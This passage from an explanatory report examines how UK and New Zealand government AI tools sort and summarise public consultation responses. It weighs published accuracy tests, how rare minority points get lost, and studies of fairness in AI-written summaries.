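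Consult first labels responses as agreeing or disagreeing, so it can look for themes on each side separately. This may help the smaller side, whose objections could be overlooked if they were in the same batch as the majority's points. The two labels don't suit conditional answers. For example, someone who would ban disposable vapes from shops but let pharmacies supply them to smokers agrees with part of the proposal and rejects the rest.

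When the tool merges similar topics, it can easily lose a rare but specific point, such as "infusion pump", in a broad theme like "equipment". The neutral rewording, which might turn "a ban would drive people back to smoking" into "effect on smoking", lets people on both sides share a theme and stops the list from favouring one of them. But a minister who sees 2,000 mentions of "effect on smoking" in a table can't tell whether people expect more smoking or less. The agree-or-disagree label helps only partly, since someone can support a ban for environmental reasons and still fear that it will increase smoking.

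The policy team decides the final list of themes at theme sign-off, and DSIT evidently wanted users to have this control. When it considered BERTopic, an older program that groups texts by similarity, one of its objections was that users could not easily influence the topics, for example when they already had their own list.

CAT's reviewers have similar powers and can remove themes "deemed unimportant from a policy perspective". Many removals are harmless. Reviewers told the Department for Transport that they had deleted duplicates and themes that were irrelevant or too specific. They must also justify each theme on the final list with a comment. But the people who judge what matters for the policy are often the people who proposed it, and they may well think an objection to the whole idea is unimportant when only the details are left to settle.

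CAT makes this worse by matching themes to responses only after the review. If reviewers remove a theme, nobody counts how many people raised it, so a minister or critic who later asks about it will find no figure. CAT's separate list of rare but important points offers some protection, but the same reviewers can remove items from that list.

### How a missing option became public support

The vaping consultation's questions on packaging show how a framing choice can pass through all three stages. The department asked which of three options would be the most effective way to restrict packaging: banning cartoons and other imagery that appeals to children, banning all imagery and colouring, or banning all imagery, colouring and branding. The options did not include leaving the packaging alone or "don't know".

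That choice affected whose answers counted. People who opposed any restriction could skip the question, but the department calculated its percentages from those who answered, so skipping removed them from the result. They could also explain their objection in a text box or answer a follow-up question asking people who disagreed with regulating packaging for alternative measures, but neither produced a figure for opposition. The published results were 35.8% for the mildest option, 18.2% for the second and 46.1% for the strictest, so the table showed everybody favouring some restriction.

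Software then grouped similar comments by the words they used, and at least two officials gave each group a theme after looking at a sample of quotations. They reported that a common theme, whichever option people had chosen, was that packaging appeals to children and that somebody needs to act. Shortly before the question, the consultation document had told respondents that vapes are "designed to appeal to children, and this must stop". Respondents may already have believed this, but the analysis can't distinguish views they already held from ones they repeated from the document.

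The question about shop displays had the same flaw, because both of its options put vapes behind the counter. According to the executive summary of the Department of Health and Social Care's report, respondents were "mostly in favour" of the measures on youth vaping, "particularly restricting point of sale displays and restricting packaging". The main questions about those two measures gave respondents no option to reject them.

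The claim about public support may still be true. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, 75% of adults in Great Britain supported banning sweet names, cartoons and bright colours on vape packaging. But the consultation's tick-box question couldn't have produced a different answer. The full report prints the question and its options beside the results, so a careful reader can spot the problem, but a minister who reads only the executive summary can't. A language model given only the ticked answers would probably repeat the error, because those answers don't show that an option was missing.

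### Whether a prompt leaves a better record

This case also weakens the argument for blaming AI for laundering. People wrote the questions, set the exclusions and named the themes. Human analysts also start reading the responses with ideas about what matters, which they rarely write down. It is unclear how much a manual theme list depends on who writes it. When the Department for Transport reviewed the research, it found no examples of human teams independently making lists from the same responses and comparing them.

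A prompt, by contrast, is a written instruction that others can read, criticise and run again. An auditor could therefore run a split-ballot experiment on the analysis itself, giving a model the same responses twice, once with the department's account of its aims and once with an account by the policy's opponents, to see which themes change. In DSIT's test, Consult took three minutes over work that took people six hours, so the comparison would be quick. It would be much harder with human analysts, who would need weeks for a large consultation and could not forget the first version before starting the second.

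This advantage has limits. Models give somewhat different results each time, so the auditor would need several runs of each version to distinguish the effect of the prompt from chance. Because repeating the analysis is easy, a commissioner can also run it many times and keep the version it likes. A prompt is an incomplete record without the name and version of the model; the Department for Transport had to rewrite and retest its prompts whenever it changed models. CAT's explanations of why it created or merged a theme are useful to reviewers, but a model's explanation may not reflect what produced the output. The prompt also doesn't record what the policy team did at sign-off.

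A record helps outsiders only if they can see it. DSIT has published the code for ThemeFinder, the package behind Consult, so outsiders can see how the tool works in general. To check a particular consultation, they would also need the context the department supplied and the changes its staff made. The table compares what outsiders need with what the health department published about the vaping consultation.

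| Choice | What outsiders need | What the health department published |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Full wording, answer options and background text | All of these |
| Respondents | Each rule for exclusion, the number of responses it removed, and the results with and without them | The numbers and a general description of the rule, but results only without the bots |
| Themes | The first list, the final list, and a reason and a count for every theme removed or merged | The final themes |
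| Instructions to the model | The context, prompts, model version and number of runs | Not applicable, as officials used older software |

Counts for the removed themes matter most, because without them a critic can't tell whether reviewers dropped a stray remark or the main objection. They would also be easy to produce, since the model could match responses to both the first list of themes and the final one.

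Outsiders also need the responses themselves, with personal details removed. Researchers who wanted to study the tobacco industry's arguments in the vaping consultation had to rely on a journalist. According to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, the journalist had asked for the responses of only 13 named organisations, to avoid a refusal on grounds of cost. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* records a minister telling Parliament that there were no plans to publish the names of all 896 organisations that responded. Full publication is feasible in at least some cases, since the responses to Scotland's own consultations on the subject are public, according to *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus* (2025).

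The rules for detecting bots are the only item a department has good reason to keep secret, since the next person to send bot responses could use them to avoid detection. Instead of publishing them, the department could let an independent auditor confidentially examine a random sample of the excluded responses and publish an estimate of how many came from real people.

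## How accurately AI sorts responses into themes

Once a policy team has settled its list of themes, the software labels each response with the themes it mentions. British officials have published two detailed tests of this step, one of Consult and one of the Department for Transport's CAT. Both teams concluded that their tool was about as good as human analysts. Their evidence is fairly good for common themes but thin for rare ones, mainly because of how they designed the tests.

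### Scoring a single response

Both teams rely on the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Suppose a reviewer ticks "rotas" and "infusion pump" for the nurse who wrote about both, while the tool ticks only "rotas". The tool's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 score for this response is 0.67.

The tool would also have scored 0.67 if it had found the pump and missed the rotas, because F1 doesn't measure how serious a theme is. F1 also counts the reviewer's ticks as correct, although both teams accept that another reviewer might have ticked differently.

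If neither the tool nor the reviewer finds a theme in a response, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. The Incubator for AI drops such responses, while the Department for Transport gives them a score of 1. Dropping them would lower one of the department's two overall mapping scores by one percentage point and leave the other unchanged.

### The benefits consultation

In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions consulted the public on changes to health and disability benefits. To help the department decide whether to use Consult on all the responses, 125 people checked how the tool had sorted 87,738 answers to 17 questions into themes. Each reviewer saw an answer next to the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and changed any ticks they disagreed with.

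The test had two phases. In the double-review phase, two people separately checked the same 1,000 answers to each question. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes. In the single-review phase, one person checked each answer, for up to 5,000 answers per question.

The F1 score between Consult and a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers left Consult's choice of themes unchanged for 73% of answers, while two reviewers chose identical themes for 65%. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult matched answers to themes at least as well as a human process.

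When reviewers changed something, they usually added a theme. In the single-review phase they added 19,047 ticks and removed 6,498, or about one addition for every four answers and one removal for every eleven. The Incubator for AI interprets this as reviewers being more willing than the tool to include a theme, which is reasonable, since people differ on when a theme applies. But missing ticks are harder for officials to notice than wrong ones. Someone who opens the comments under "infusion pump" will spot a stray remark about parking, but won't see the pump comments the tool left out.

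Consult had drafted the themes before the consultation closed, so later responses might have raised new points. To check, a reviewer looked at 200 answers to each question after the closing date. The F1 score was 0.849, so drafting the themes early doesn't seem to have done much harm.

### Reviewers who start from the tool's answer

All the reviewers started from Consult's ticks, and that alone would produce a gap in Consult's favour, as there is here (0.816 against 0.710). Suppose Consult ticks "rotas" for the nurse's comment. Two reviewers keep that tick, but each thinks Consult missed a theme, so one adds "infusion pump" and the other adds "equipment". Each reviewer's F1 score with Consult is 0.67, but their score with each other is only 0.5.

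Across thousands of answers, if each of two reviewers leaves Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers and their edits are independent, both will leave them unchanged for about 53% (0.73 × 0.73). Each reviewer would then agree with Consult far more often than with the other reviewer, unless the two often made the same edit.

Two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of answers, well above 53%. The comparison is rough because the 73% and the 65% come from different phases, but it suggests that the edits were not independent. Reviewers may have left the same easy answers alone, or made the same corrections to the harder ones. Where two people separately made the same correction, Consult was probably wrong.

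Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, may also have raised the scores. The median check took 19 seconds, which is long enough to read a short comment, but accepting the ticks is quicker than changing them. Anchoring would also raise agreement between reviewers, since it pulls both towards the same answer. The test can't show how many of the unchanged 73% would have received the same ticks from someone who started with an empty form.

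Reviewers overruled Consult on some material, such as the answers to three questions that a campaign had collected through another website. In the double-review phase, Consult's F1 scores against the reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' score of about 0.48 with each other. In the single-review phase, its score rose to 0.86.

The Incubator for AI found these results encouraging, but such a large jump needs an explanation. The experts may have clarified the themes between the phases, as they could in the main test, and the later reviewers may have edited less. Either is a reason for caution about the headline comparison, which sets Consult's score from one phase against the reviewers' score from the other.

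### The transport department's blind tests

The Department for Transport avoided part of this problem by testing CAT in two ways. In blind tests, human analysts worked without seeing the tool's output. In live pilots, staff started with CAT's list of themes, or with the themes it had assigned to each response, and corrected them.

| Task | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human themes that CAT found | 75% (124 of 165) | 90% |
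| F1 score for theme mapping | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anchoring probably explains some of the difference between the columns, but the data also differed. Most of the blind test answers came from people recruited online to answer survey questions, while the live pilots used responses to real government exercises. The department also upgraded its models during the work. One exercise, a call for ideas about national transport strategy, appears in both columns. CAT found 64%, 78% and 82% of the human themes on the three questions in the blind test, and 84% across 19 questions in the live pilot. This gap is smaller than the overall gap between the columns.

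The 75% is itself somewhat uncertain, because another language model decided whether each of CAT's themes matched a human one. That model scored 0.8 when the department tested it against human decisions. Only half of CAT's themes matched anything on the human lists. The test doesn't show whether each of the others is a point the analysts missed, a point they thought too minor to list, or an invention.

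For the blind mapping test, the department gave CAT the human analysts' theme list. CAT's recall was 0.90 and its precision 0.71, so it tended to assign too many themes, whereas Consult's reviewers mostly added themes it had missed. Staff in the live pilots said CAT sometimes "read too much between the lines" and occasionally misjudged whether a comment was positive or negative. CAT's score in the blind test ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across questions, so a good average doesn't guarantee a good result on the next consultation.

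A tool that draws up its own list of themes can make mistakes both in writing the list and in sorting responses into it. The Department for Transport describes a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues that compared responses sorted by a model into its own themes with responses sorted by people using a human list. The best F1 score was 0.45. The models were older than today's, but the result shows why a mapping score based on a shared list doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole process.

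The department had also hoped to use the model's internal probabilities to find doubtful ticks, so that staff could check only those. But every tick, including the ones reviewers rejected, had a probability close to 100%.

### How often people disagree

Human analysts don't reach a perfect score of 1 either, so it would be unfair to compare any of these scores with it. In an earlier test of Consult, comparing two reviewers' choices of themes gave an F1 score of 0.81, and their choices matched exactly for 62% of responses. The Department for Transport warns that experts legitimately disagree about what a comment means and that its human reference data contains mistakes.

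The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives another comparison, from the Independent Water Commission's review of water company regulation in England and Wales. It reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against two groups of experts, compared with 0.74 between the groups. It also reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

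The 83% and 55% figures are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to agree with a group of experts and each group had only one. If a third group of experts agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, and those agreements were independent, it would agree with at least one of them 80% of the time (1 − 0.45 × 0.45). The true figure would be somewhat lower, since some responses are easy for everyone, but most of the gap between 83% and 55% probably comes from the way the government counted. The F1 scores are a better guide, and Consult's advantage on them is modest.

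CAT's blind tests provide stronger evidence that a tool can match people. To compare agreement fairly, the researchers used a measure called kappa, because simple percentages are misleading when most themes are absent from most responses. A tool that never ticked "infusion pump" would agree with a careful analyst on 97% of the hospital's comments. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

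The tool that never ticks "infusion pump" has an observed and an expected agreement of 97% each, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Three trained crowd-workers (people hired online for small tasks) separately sorted every answer to eight questions. On each question, CAT's kappa with the workers was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than their kappa with one another. Anchoring can't explain this, because the workers had not seen CAT's answers. One possible reason is that individual people make different mistakes, while CAT takes a majority vote among several models and so tends to give a typical reading.

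The department also compared CAT with two of its own researchers, rather than crowd-workers. The researchers separately sorted 50 responses to one question about transport strategy. They agreed with each other (kappa 0.77) more than CAT agreed with the human analysis (0.60). The sample was small, and the researchers had developed the theme list together, which would have helped them to agree. Still, this is the only blind comparison in the department's report between CAT and two professional researchers. *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis* (Wen, Clough and Paton, 2025) found a level of agreement similar to CAT's between GPT-4o and human coders (kappa 0.61 to 0.65), using data from Tearfund, a British Christian charity.

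A tool can sort responses consistently without sorting them accurately. In a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues that the Department for Transport cites, repeated runs of ChatGPT gave the same label about 97% of the time, while trained human annotators agreed with each other about 79% of the time. Consistency makes it easier to compare one group of responses with another. But if the tool doesn't label "the drip keeps cutting out" as a complaint about the pump, it may well make that mistake every time. Among several human analysts, at least one might recognise the complaint, although people, unlike the tool, get tired.

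### Rare points

Common themes dominate the overall scores, so the scores are a poor guide to how accurately AI handles minority positions. The Incubator for AI separately checked whether reviewers' edits would change the order of the themes, from most to least common. Themes moved by half a place on average, and none moved by more than three. But the test covered only the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of the answers to their question, because a handful of ticks can move a rarer theme several places. That is a sensible way to compare rankings, but it would have excluded the hospital's pump, at 3%.

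Reviewers could also mark an answer "none of the above" if it raised a point not on the list. They did so for 4.5% of answers in the single-review phase, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI infers that the list had no major gaps, which seems right, but an unlisted minority position would be among those 3,200 answers. Consult could not apply this label, so people found these points only by reading the answers.

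In an earlier trial, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, Consult had a similar option called "Other". It used this option 47 times, and the reviewers used it 793 times. The Incubator for AI reported in March 2025 that the reviewers added it to 14% of responses. In about a third of these cases, Consult had marked the response as giving no reason.

Not all of these were missed themes, since reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake or to record a negative opinion. When they looked again, they found that most of the points had been on the longer list that Consult produced before its final round of merging. They concluded they should have trusted the tool's original themes more and changed them less. Many of the rarer points were lost while the software and the staff were shortening the list.

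The Scottish trial is also one of the few to give enough detail to compare rare and common themes. Consult's overall F1 score was 0.76, and reviewers left the themes it assigned unchanged for 60% of responses. For one question, the Incubator for AI published how many ticks reviewers added and removed for each of ten themes, so readers can calculate Consult's recall for each theme.

| Themes, by number of mentions after review | Mentions after review | Mentions Consult had found | Recall |
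|---|---|---|---|
| Three most common (142 to 329 each) | 721 | 600 | 83% |
| Other seven (10 to 74 each) | 307 | 212 | 69% |

Consult found only 5 of 10 mentions of the rarest theme, but 11 of 12 of the second rarest, so the pattern is not uniform. These figures come from one question in one trial, and the true recall may be lower because the reviewers had seen the tool's ticks. If the same pattern held in the hospital, the board would see counts of about 250 for 300 rota complaints and about 20 for 30 pump complaints, before including any wrong ticks.

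CAT deliberately looks for rare points and puts them in a separate list of "golden insights". Staff correct the list, and the models then identify the responses that contain each remaining insight. In a consultation on booking rules for driving tests, the final lists averaged 64 golden insights per question, compared with 16 main themes. A list like that would give the pump a much better chance of reaching a decision maker.

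The Department for Transport reports 90% recall for golden insights, meaning that 90% of the 749 insights on the final lists were already in CAT's draft. But staff always started from that draft, so recall could fall below 100% only if they reworded an insight substantially or noticed one that CAT had missed. The blind tests included rare themes but didn't separate them from the main ones, so they give no figure to compare with the 90%.

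Staff were also unlikely to notice a missing rare point, because they usually read only a random sample. The department's method for choosing the sample size assumes that a main theme appears in at least 5% of responses. In its example, reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives about 95% confidence of seeing all 15 main themes. A point made by ten of the 5,000 people would appear in only about one in five such samples. The driving test consultation had an average of 25,600 responses per question, so a sample of similar size would be even less likely to include a point made by ten people. CAT's 100% recall for golden insights in that consultation mostly means that nobody added one.

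The results from a call for evidence on cutting emissions from ports are more reassuring. It received an average of 34 responses per question, and staff checked all of them and also found nothing to add to CAT's golden insights. However, they could see CAT's list as they checked, and a rare point is much easier to spot among 34 responses than among 25,600.

Analysts who draw up themes by hand from a sample also miss rare points, but CAT processes every response, so it at least has a chance of finding a warning that only ten people wrote. To measure how often it does, analysts would have to read a large set of responses in full and list the rare points themselves before seeing CAT's list.

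### Accuracy across groups of people

Both teams checked whether their tool makes more mistakes with responses from some groups than from others. This could happen if a model does worse with slang or with the English of people who mainly speak another language.

The Department for Transport analysed answers to three questions from about 1,200 people. It used a regression to estimate the link between the F1 score and each of six characteristics (age, gender, ethnicity, education, main language and disability) while holding the other five constant. Together, the characteristics explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Scores were 0.03 higher for people from Asian and mixed ethnic backgrounds than for White people. They were 0.01 lower for people whose main language was not English, a difference that could easily be chance.

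These results are reassuring for the people in the sample. But all of them came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, so they probably wrote English and used computers fairly well. Only 11 were aged 70 or over and only 7 had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse separately. People whose writing a model is most likely to misread were probably underrepresented.

The Incubator for AI compared Consult's accuracy for disabled and non-disabled people in the benefits consultation. The average F1 score was 0.819 for disabled people and 0.815 for non-disabled people. Reviewers chose "none of the above" for 4.4% of answers in both groups, so the theme list seems to have suited both equally well. For people who preferred not to say whether they were disabled, it was 5.8%. Judging by the confidence intervals, disabled people wrote several times as many answers as non-disabled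 people. They were the majority in this consultation, so the comparison doesn't show how Consult would treat a small group.

The Department for Transport reports that Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) found that the mistakes language models make when sorting interviews into themes vary systematically with who is speaking. But they did not find the same groups at a disadvantage across different themes and models.

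The two findings can both be true. The department's F1 score averages over all the themes in a response, so mistakes on separate themes can cancel out. Suppose a tool misses some of women's comments about childcare and just as many of men's comments about parking. Its average score could be the same for both groups, but the board would underestimate how much women care about childcare. The department also analysed its three questions separately, and the small differences between groups varied from question to question. The department would have to compare the groups theme by theme to detect the problem Ashwin and colleagues describe, which requires far more responses.

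A tool can sort common themes equally accurately for every demographic group and still miss minority opinions, because the people who hold them may come from every group. Suppose 500 men and 500 women answer the hospital's survey, and 15 of each write only about the pump. A tool that misses only the pump comments would still average 0.97 for both men and women, so comparing the two groups would show no bias, even though the board would never hear about the pump.

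The result could look even better if the pump were missing from the theme list. Reviewers would then have no pump theme to tick, so under the Incubator for AI's rules the 30 comments would drop out of the calculation, and the average score would be a perfect 1 for both groups.

### Trials that measured speed but not accuracy

Most other trials provide less evidence about accuracy. In 2026, five English planning authorities tested PlanAI, the tool for responses to local development plans. According to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), planning officers checked whether the AI summaries properly captured the responses. The authorities reported efficiency gains of around 90%, but the ministry's July account of the results gives no accuracy score. Greenwich found that the tool had matched some comments to the wrong policies, especially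 where policies overlapped. MHCLG describes the output as an impartial account of all responses, but that claim is hard to judge without an error rate.

In London, Lambeth's consultation teams compared the council's tool with their usual analysis. LOTI reports that the teams' feedback was very positive but gives no accuracy figures. Transport for London planned controlled trials from March 2026 on anonymised responses, according to its *AI Public Disclosure Statement*.

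Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a New Zealand trial of three language models with three government ministries. RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025) reports on several other experiments there but gives no accuracy figures. In Hamilton, a researcher used ChatGPT to extract people's positions, reasons and requests from thousands of planning submissions. Nelson's council used AI to summarise 1,505 submissions on its long-term plan. Its staff and elected members also read every submission, so they could catch points the AI had missed, but this took up much of the time that AI might have saved.

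In an early consultation on the Regulatory Standards Bill, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation used a language model to classify 22,821 submissions by whether they supported the proposal. Staff then identified themes by hand in a sample of 939 and looked at another 605 separately. If they chose the 939 at random, a point that 20 people made had about a 43% chance of not appearing in that sample.

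## How minority positions drop out of the written summary

Even a perfect table of themes doesn't guarantee that a minority position reaches the decision maker. Suppose the software has found all 30 comments about the hospital's infusion pump. A person or a language model still has to summarise the results on one page for the board, perhaps in only ten sentences. If each theme got space in proportion to its number of comments, the pump comments would get 0.3 of a sentence, which in practice probably means none.

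### What a fair summary could mean

Researchers have usually called a summary fair if it gives each group space in proportion to the group's size. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this rule works badly when many people make the same point. A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how the rule can conflict with two other reasonable rules.

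Twelve nurses comment on a new rota. Eight support it, four for better sleep and four for longer weekends. The other four oppose it, each for a different reason: childcare, lost night pay, rushed handovers and the time of the last bus. The summary has room for six points, one per sentence.

| Rule | Sentences for supporters | Sentences for opponents | Supporters whose reason appears | Opponents whose reason appears |
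|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space in proportion to numbers | 4 | 2 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Equal space for each side | 3 | 3 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Equal chance that each person's point appears | 2 | 4 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |

Dividing the space in proportion to support drops two of the opponents' reasons and makes the summary repeat itself, because the supporters have only two points to fill four sentences. Giving every nurse the same chance gets all the reasons in, but two thirds of the page goes to objections to a rota that two thirds of the nurses support. A hurried reader could easily misjudge the majority, so this kind of summary has to indicate how many nurses hold each view. A phrase such as "most nurses" or "a few" is often enough.

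Li and colleagues prefer the equal-chance rule and turn it into a score, which they call equal coverage. An AI model estimates whether each comment implies each sentence of the summary, after the researchers have split long sentences and removed repeats. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen comment implies a randomly chosen sentence, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the same chance within each of K groups. Then

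unfairness = (|p − p₁| + |p − p₂| + … + |p − p_K|) / K

In the example, this score is 0.0625 for proportional space, 0.025 for equal space and 0 for equal chances. The researchers also ran a small test with human readers, whose judgments fitted this score better than the proportional one. But the test measured which score better matched the researchers' own idea of fairness, so it doesn't show which idea a government should adopt.

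A system can also be unfair in a way that no single summary reveals. A tool that slightly favours critics in every summary may have the same average unfairness as one that favours critics half the time and supporters the other half. Li and colleagues therefore also check whether the errors cancel out across many summaries. In most of the 13 models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, the errors did not fully cancel out, and the models tended to overrepresent particular groups. This check is useful for a government that runs hundreds of consultations a year, but it does little for people whose only consultation was summarised unfairly.

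Someone has to define the groups before any of these rules can be applied. As with the accuracy tests, treating those groups equally doesn't guarantee that the pump appears in the summary.

### The DeliberationBank study

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, asked people whether AI summaries reflected their own views. They recruited 300 Americans for each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from varying numbers of these opinions.

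Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their opinion on the question. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers call the opinions and ratings DeliberationBank.

To test more models than people could rate, the researchers trained a small AI model on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings and kept the other 900 to check it. Given the question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts that person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used it to score summaries by 18 language models. The models differed little, with overall averages ranging from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini.

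For the minority test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. They counted only those who said yes as the minority, and grouped those who weren't sure with those who said no.

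The researchers also looked for minority opinions without asking anyone. They turned each opinion into an embedding and measured how crowded its surroundings were:

local outlier factor = average density around the opinion's 20 nearest neighbours / density around the opinion itself

An ordinary opinion scores about 1, and an isolated one scores higher. The researchers calculated the scores for tariffs separately among people with positive, negative and neutral views, and the scores for AI within eight topic clusters. They then selected roughly the most unusual tenth of responses. One person thought tariffs helped restart conversations about race, and another used AI for advice on fermenting kombucha.

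| Group compared with everyone else | Gap in representativeness, tariffs | Gap in representativeness, AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who called their own view a minority one | up to 0.08, depending on the model | about 0.02 |
| Statistically unusual opinions | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

Random groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the gaps. The researchers also repeated the test for unusual opinions on all ten original questions, with 300 opinions per question. The average gap was 0.036, and every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040.

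The two ways of finding a minority picked out mostly different people. On tariffs, the published overlap figures imply that roughly 110 of the 1,000 participants called their view a minority one and 108 had statistically unusual opinions, but only about 18 were in both groups. About 12 would have been in both by chance, so feeling outnumbered and saying something unusual seem to be almost unrelated.

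Average scores rose as the researchers increased the number of opinions given to the models from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues infer that the models can't make good use of larger sets. A reading more favourable to the models is that the average person was no worse represented when the summary had to cover 300 opinions instead of 100. But the average could stay level even if rare points disappeared.

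The researchers tested two models on up to 1,000 comments and found no consistent advantage for comments near the start or the end. These results don't support their introduction's claim to have found order bias, meaning that an opinion's position in the input affects how well the summary represents it. At least at that scale, someone who responds to a consultation on its last day needn't worry that their comment will be represented less well because it comes last. In larger consultations, software may have to summarise the responses in batches, which creates other ways for opinions to be lost.

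### How large the gaps really are

The scale makes gaps of 0.03 and 0.08 look smaller than they are. The researchers fitted the 1-to-5 ratings into the middle half of the 0-to-1 scale because they used the full range for comparisons between two summaries, so one step on the five-point scale is 0.125. The largest gap on tariffs is about two thirds of the step between "mostly represented" and "partially represented", and the average gap across the ten questions is a little under a third of that step.

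An average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. A gap of 0.036 could mean that the summaries reflected every unusual opinion slightly less well, or that most unusual opinions were represented as well as any others but about one in 14 dropped from "fully represented" to "not represented". For the pump, the second would be much worse.

The bigger doubt is about how accurate the automatic judge is. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is much better than the general-purpose language models the researchers tried as judges with the same instructions, but it leaves a lot of room for error on any one opinion. Random errors mostly cancel out across 1,000 opinions, so the gaps are unlikely to be chance, but systematic errors would remain. The judge was trained on a few thousand ratings and may give low scores to opinions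 unlike those in its training data, even when the summary covers them. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation with people's ratings of how well a summary represented them fell from 0.47 to 0.20.

A few hundred people who had called their view a minority one could have read and rated the summary themselves, which would have settled the matter. The 4,500 human raters did judge how well summaries reflected their own opinions, but the minority test used different participants, and the judge scored the summaries on their behalf.

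The two definitions of a minority also don't quite fit the hospital's problem. People who say their view is unusual may be wrong. One of the study's examples is someone who was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which was a common position. The statistical method would probably miss the 30 similar comments about the pump, because each has 20 close neighbours that also mention it, so none looks isolated. And because the researchers searched for unusual tariff opinions within each side, the method can't detect a summary that underrepresents the smaller side as a whole.

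The study is still good evidence of a consistent tilt, because the gap appears for all 18 models and on every question. It is weaker evidence of how often a summary drops a clear, important point made by 3% of respondents.

### Why rare views are at a disadvantage

Rarity is the most obvious explanation, but it can't be the only one. A model that looks for the main patterns in 1,000 comments will pick up a point made by hundreds of people before one made by ten. Zhu and colleagues think this is why the gap was largest for tariffs, where fewer people called their view a minority one. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) found that the majority dominated summaries less when the model was given a smaller, balanced selection of opinions, which also fits this explanation. However, Trienes and colleagues found with medical studies that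 frequency alone did not predict which types of information models kept.

Hedged wording may also make minority views easier to miss. In DeliberationBank, people who felt they were in a minority often used phrases such as "I'm not sure". A nurse might write, "It may be nothing, but the pump on my ward has stopped twice this week." An experienced manager would probably take that seriously because of the details, but a summariser that picks out clear positions could leave it out.

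Personal experience seems to be at particular risk. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) finds that AI summaries of people's life stories give too little emphasis to emotionally weighty events. Psychologists who read the summaries noticed the same problem. The models also identified self-awareness as a value much less often for Black men, and larger models did not necessarily do better. Each summary covered only one person's story, so competition from a majority can't explain the loss.

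*DOCKET* (2026) finds a similar preference in comments that language models wrote on proposed US rules. Procedural points made up 60% of claims in the models' comments, compared with 16% in human comments, while claims from experience almost vanished, at 0.8%. In the human comments, industry wrote mainly about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety, so an agency needs all of them to get the full range of concerns. The researchers warn that a summariser with the same preference would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said". This is plausible, but the study tested what models write when asked for a comment, not what they leave out when summarising other people's comments.

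Minority positions probably also drop out because a summary is supposed to read smoothly. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that when people disagree, any coherence in the summary comes from the summariser and not from the opinions. A paragraph with one clear message reads better than one that keeps adding exceptions, and minority positions would often appear in those exceptions.

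These explanations come mostly from looking at examples, and the researchers did not test them against each other. A fairly easy test would be to add the same ten pump comments to a large set of responses, hedged in one version and confident in the other, and count how often the comments reach the summary in each. Varying the number of pump comments would show how much rarity matters.

### Omission, softening and false consensus

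A minority position can be omitted from a written summary, softened, or hidden by false consensus. Suppose a minority warns that a pump "will kill someone". Omission leaves the warning out, while softening turns it into "some concerns about reliability". False consensus presents one side of a dispute as everyone's view, for example "staff welcome the new rota" when a third of them oppose it.

Omission is the hardest kind of error for a reader to notice, and it can reverse the balance of an argument. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which one argument supports a proposal and three oppose it. If a summary leaves out the three opposing arguments, the supporting share rises from 25% to 100%, and net opposition appears as net support. The paper's method detects this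 by mapping which arguments support or attack each proposal in both the debate and the summary. The mapping involves some judgment, since the experts who labelled pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates agreed with each other only 77% of the time.

Using several models doesn't necessarily prevent omission. Najera and colleagues had four models label the themes in comments on food assistance, and the models disagreed a lot. A person also labelled 40 of the comments, then saw the models' labels and could keep the original label, adopt a model's or write a new one. The revised labels often described the comment in a way none of the models had suggested. The test was small, with one annotator and labels of only a few words, but it suggests that four models can overlook the same thing.

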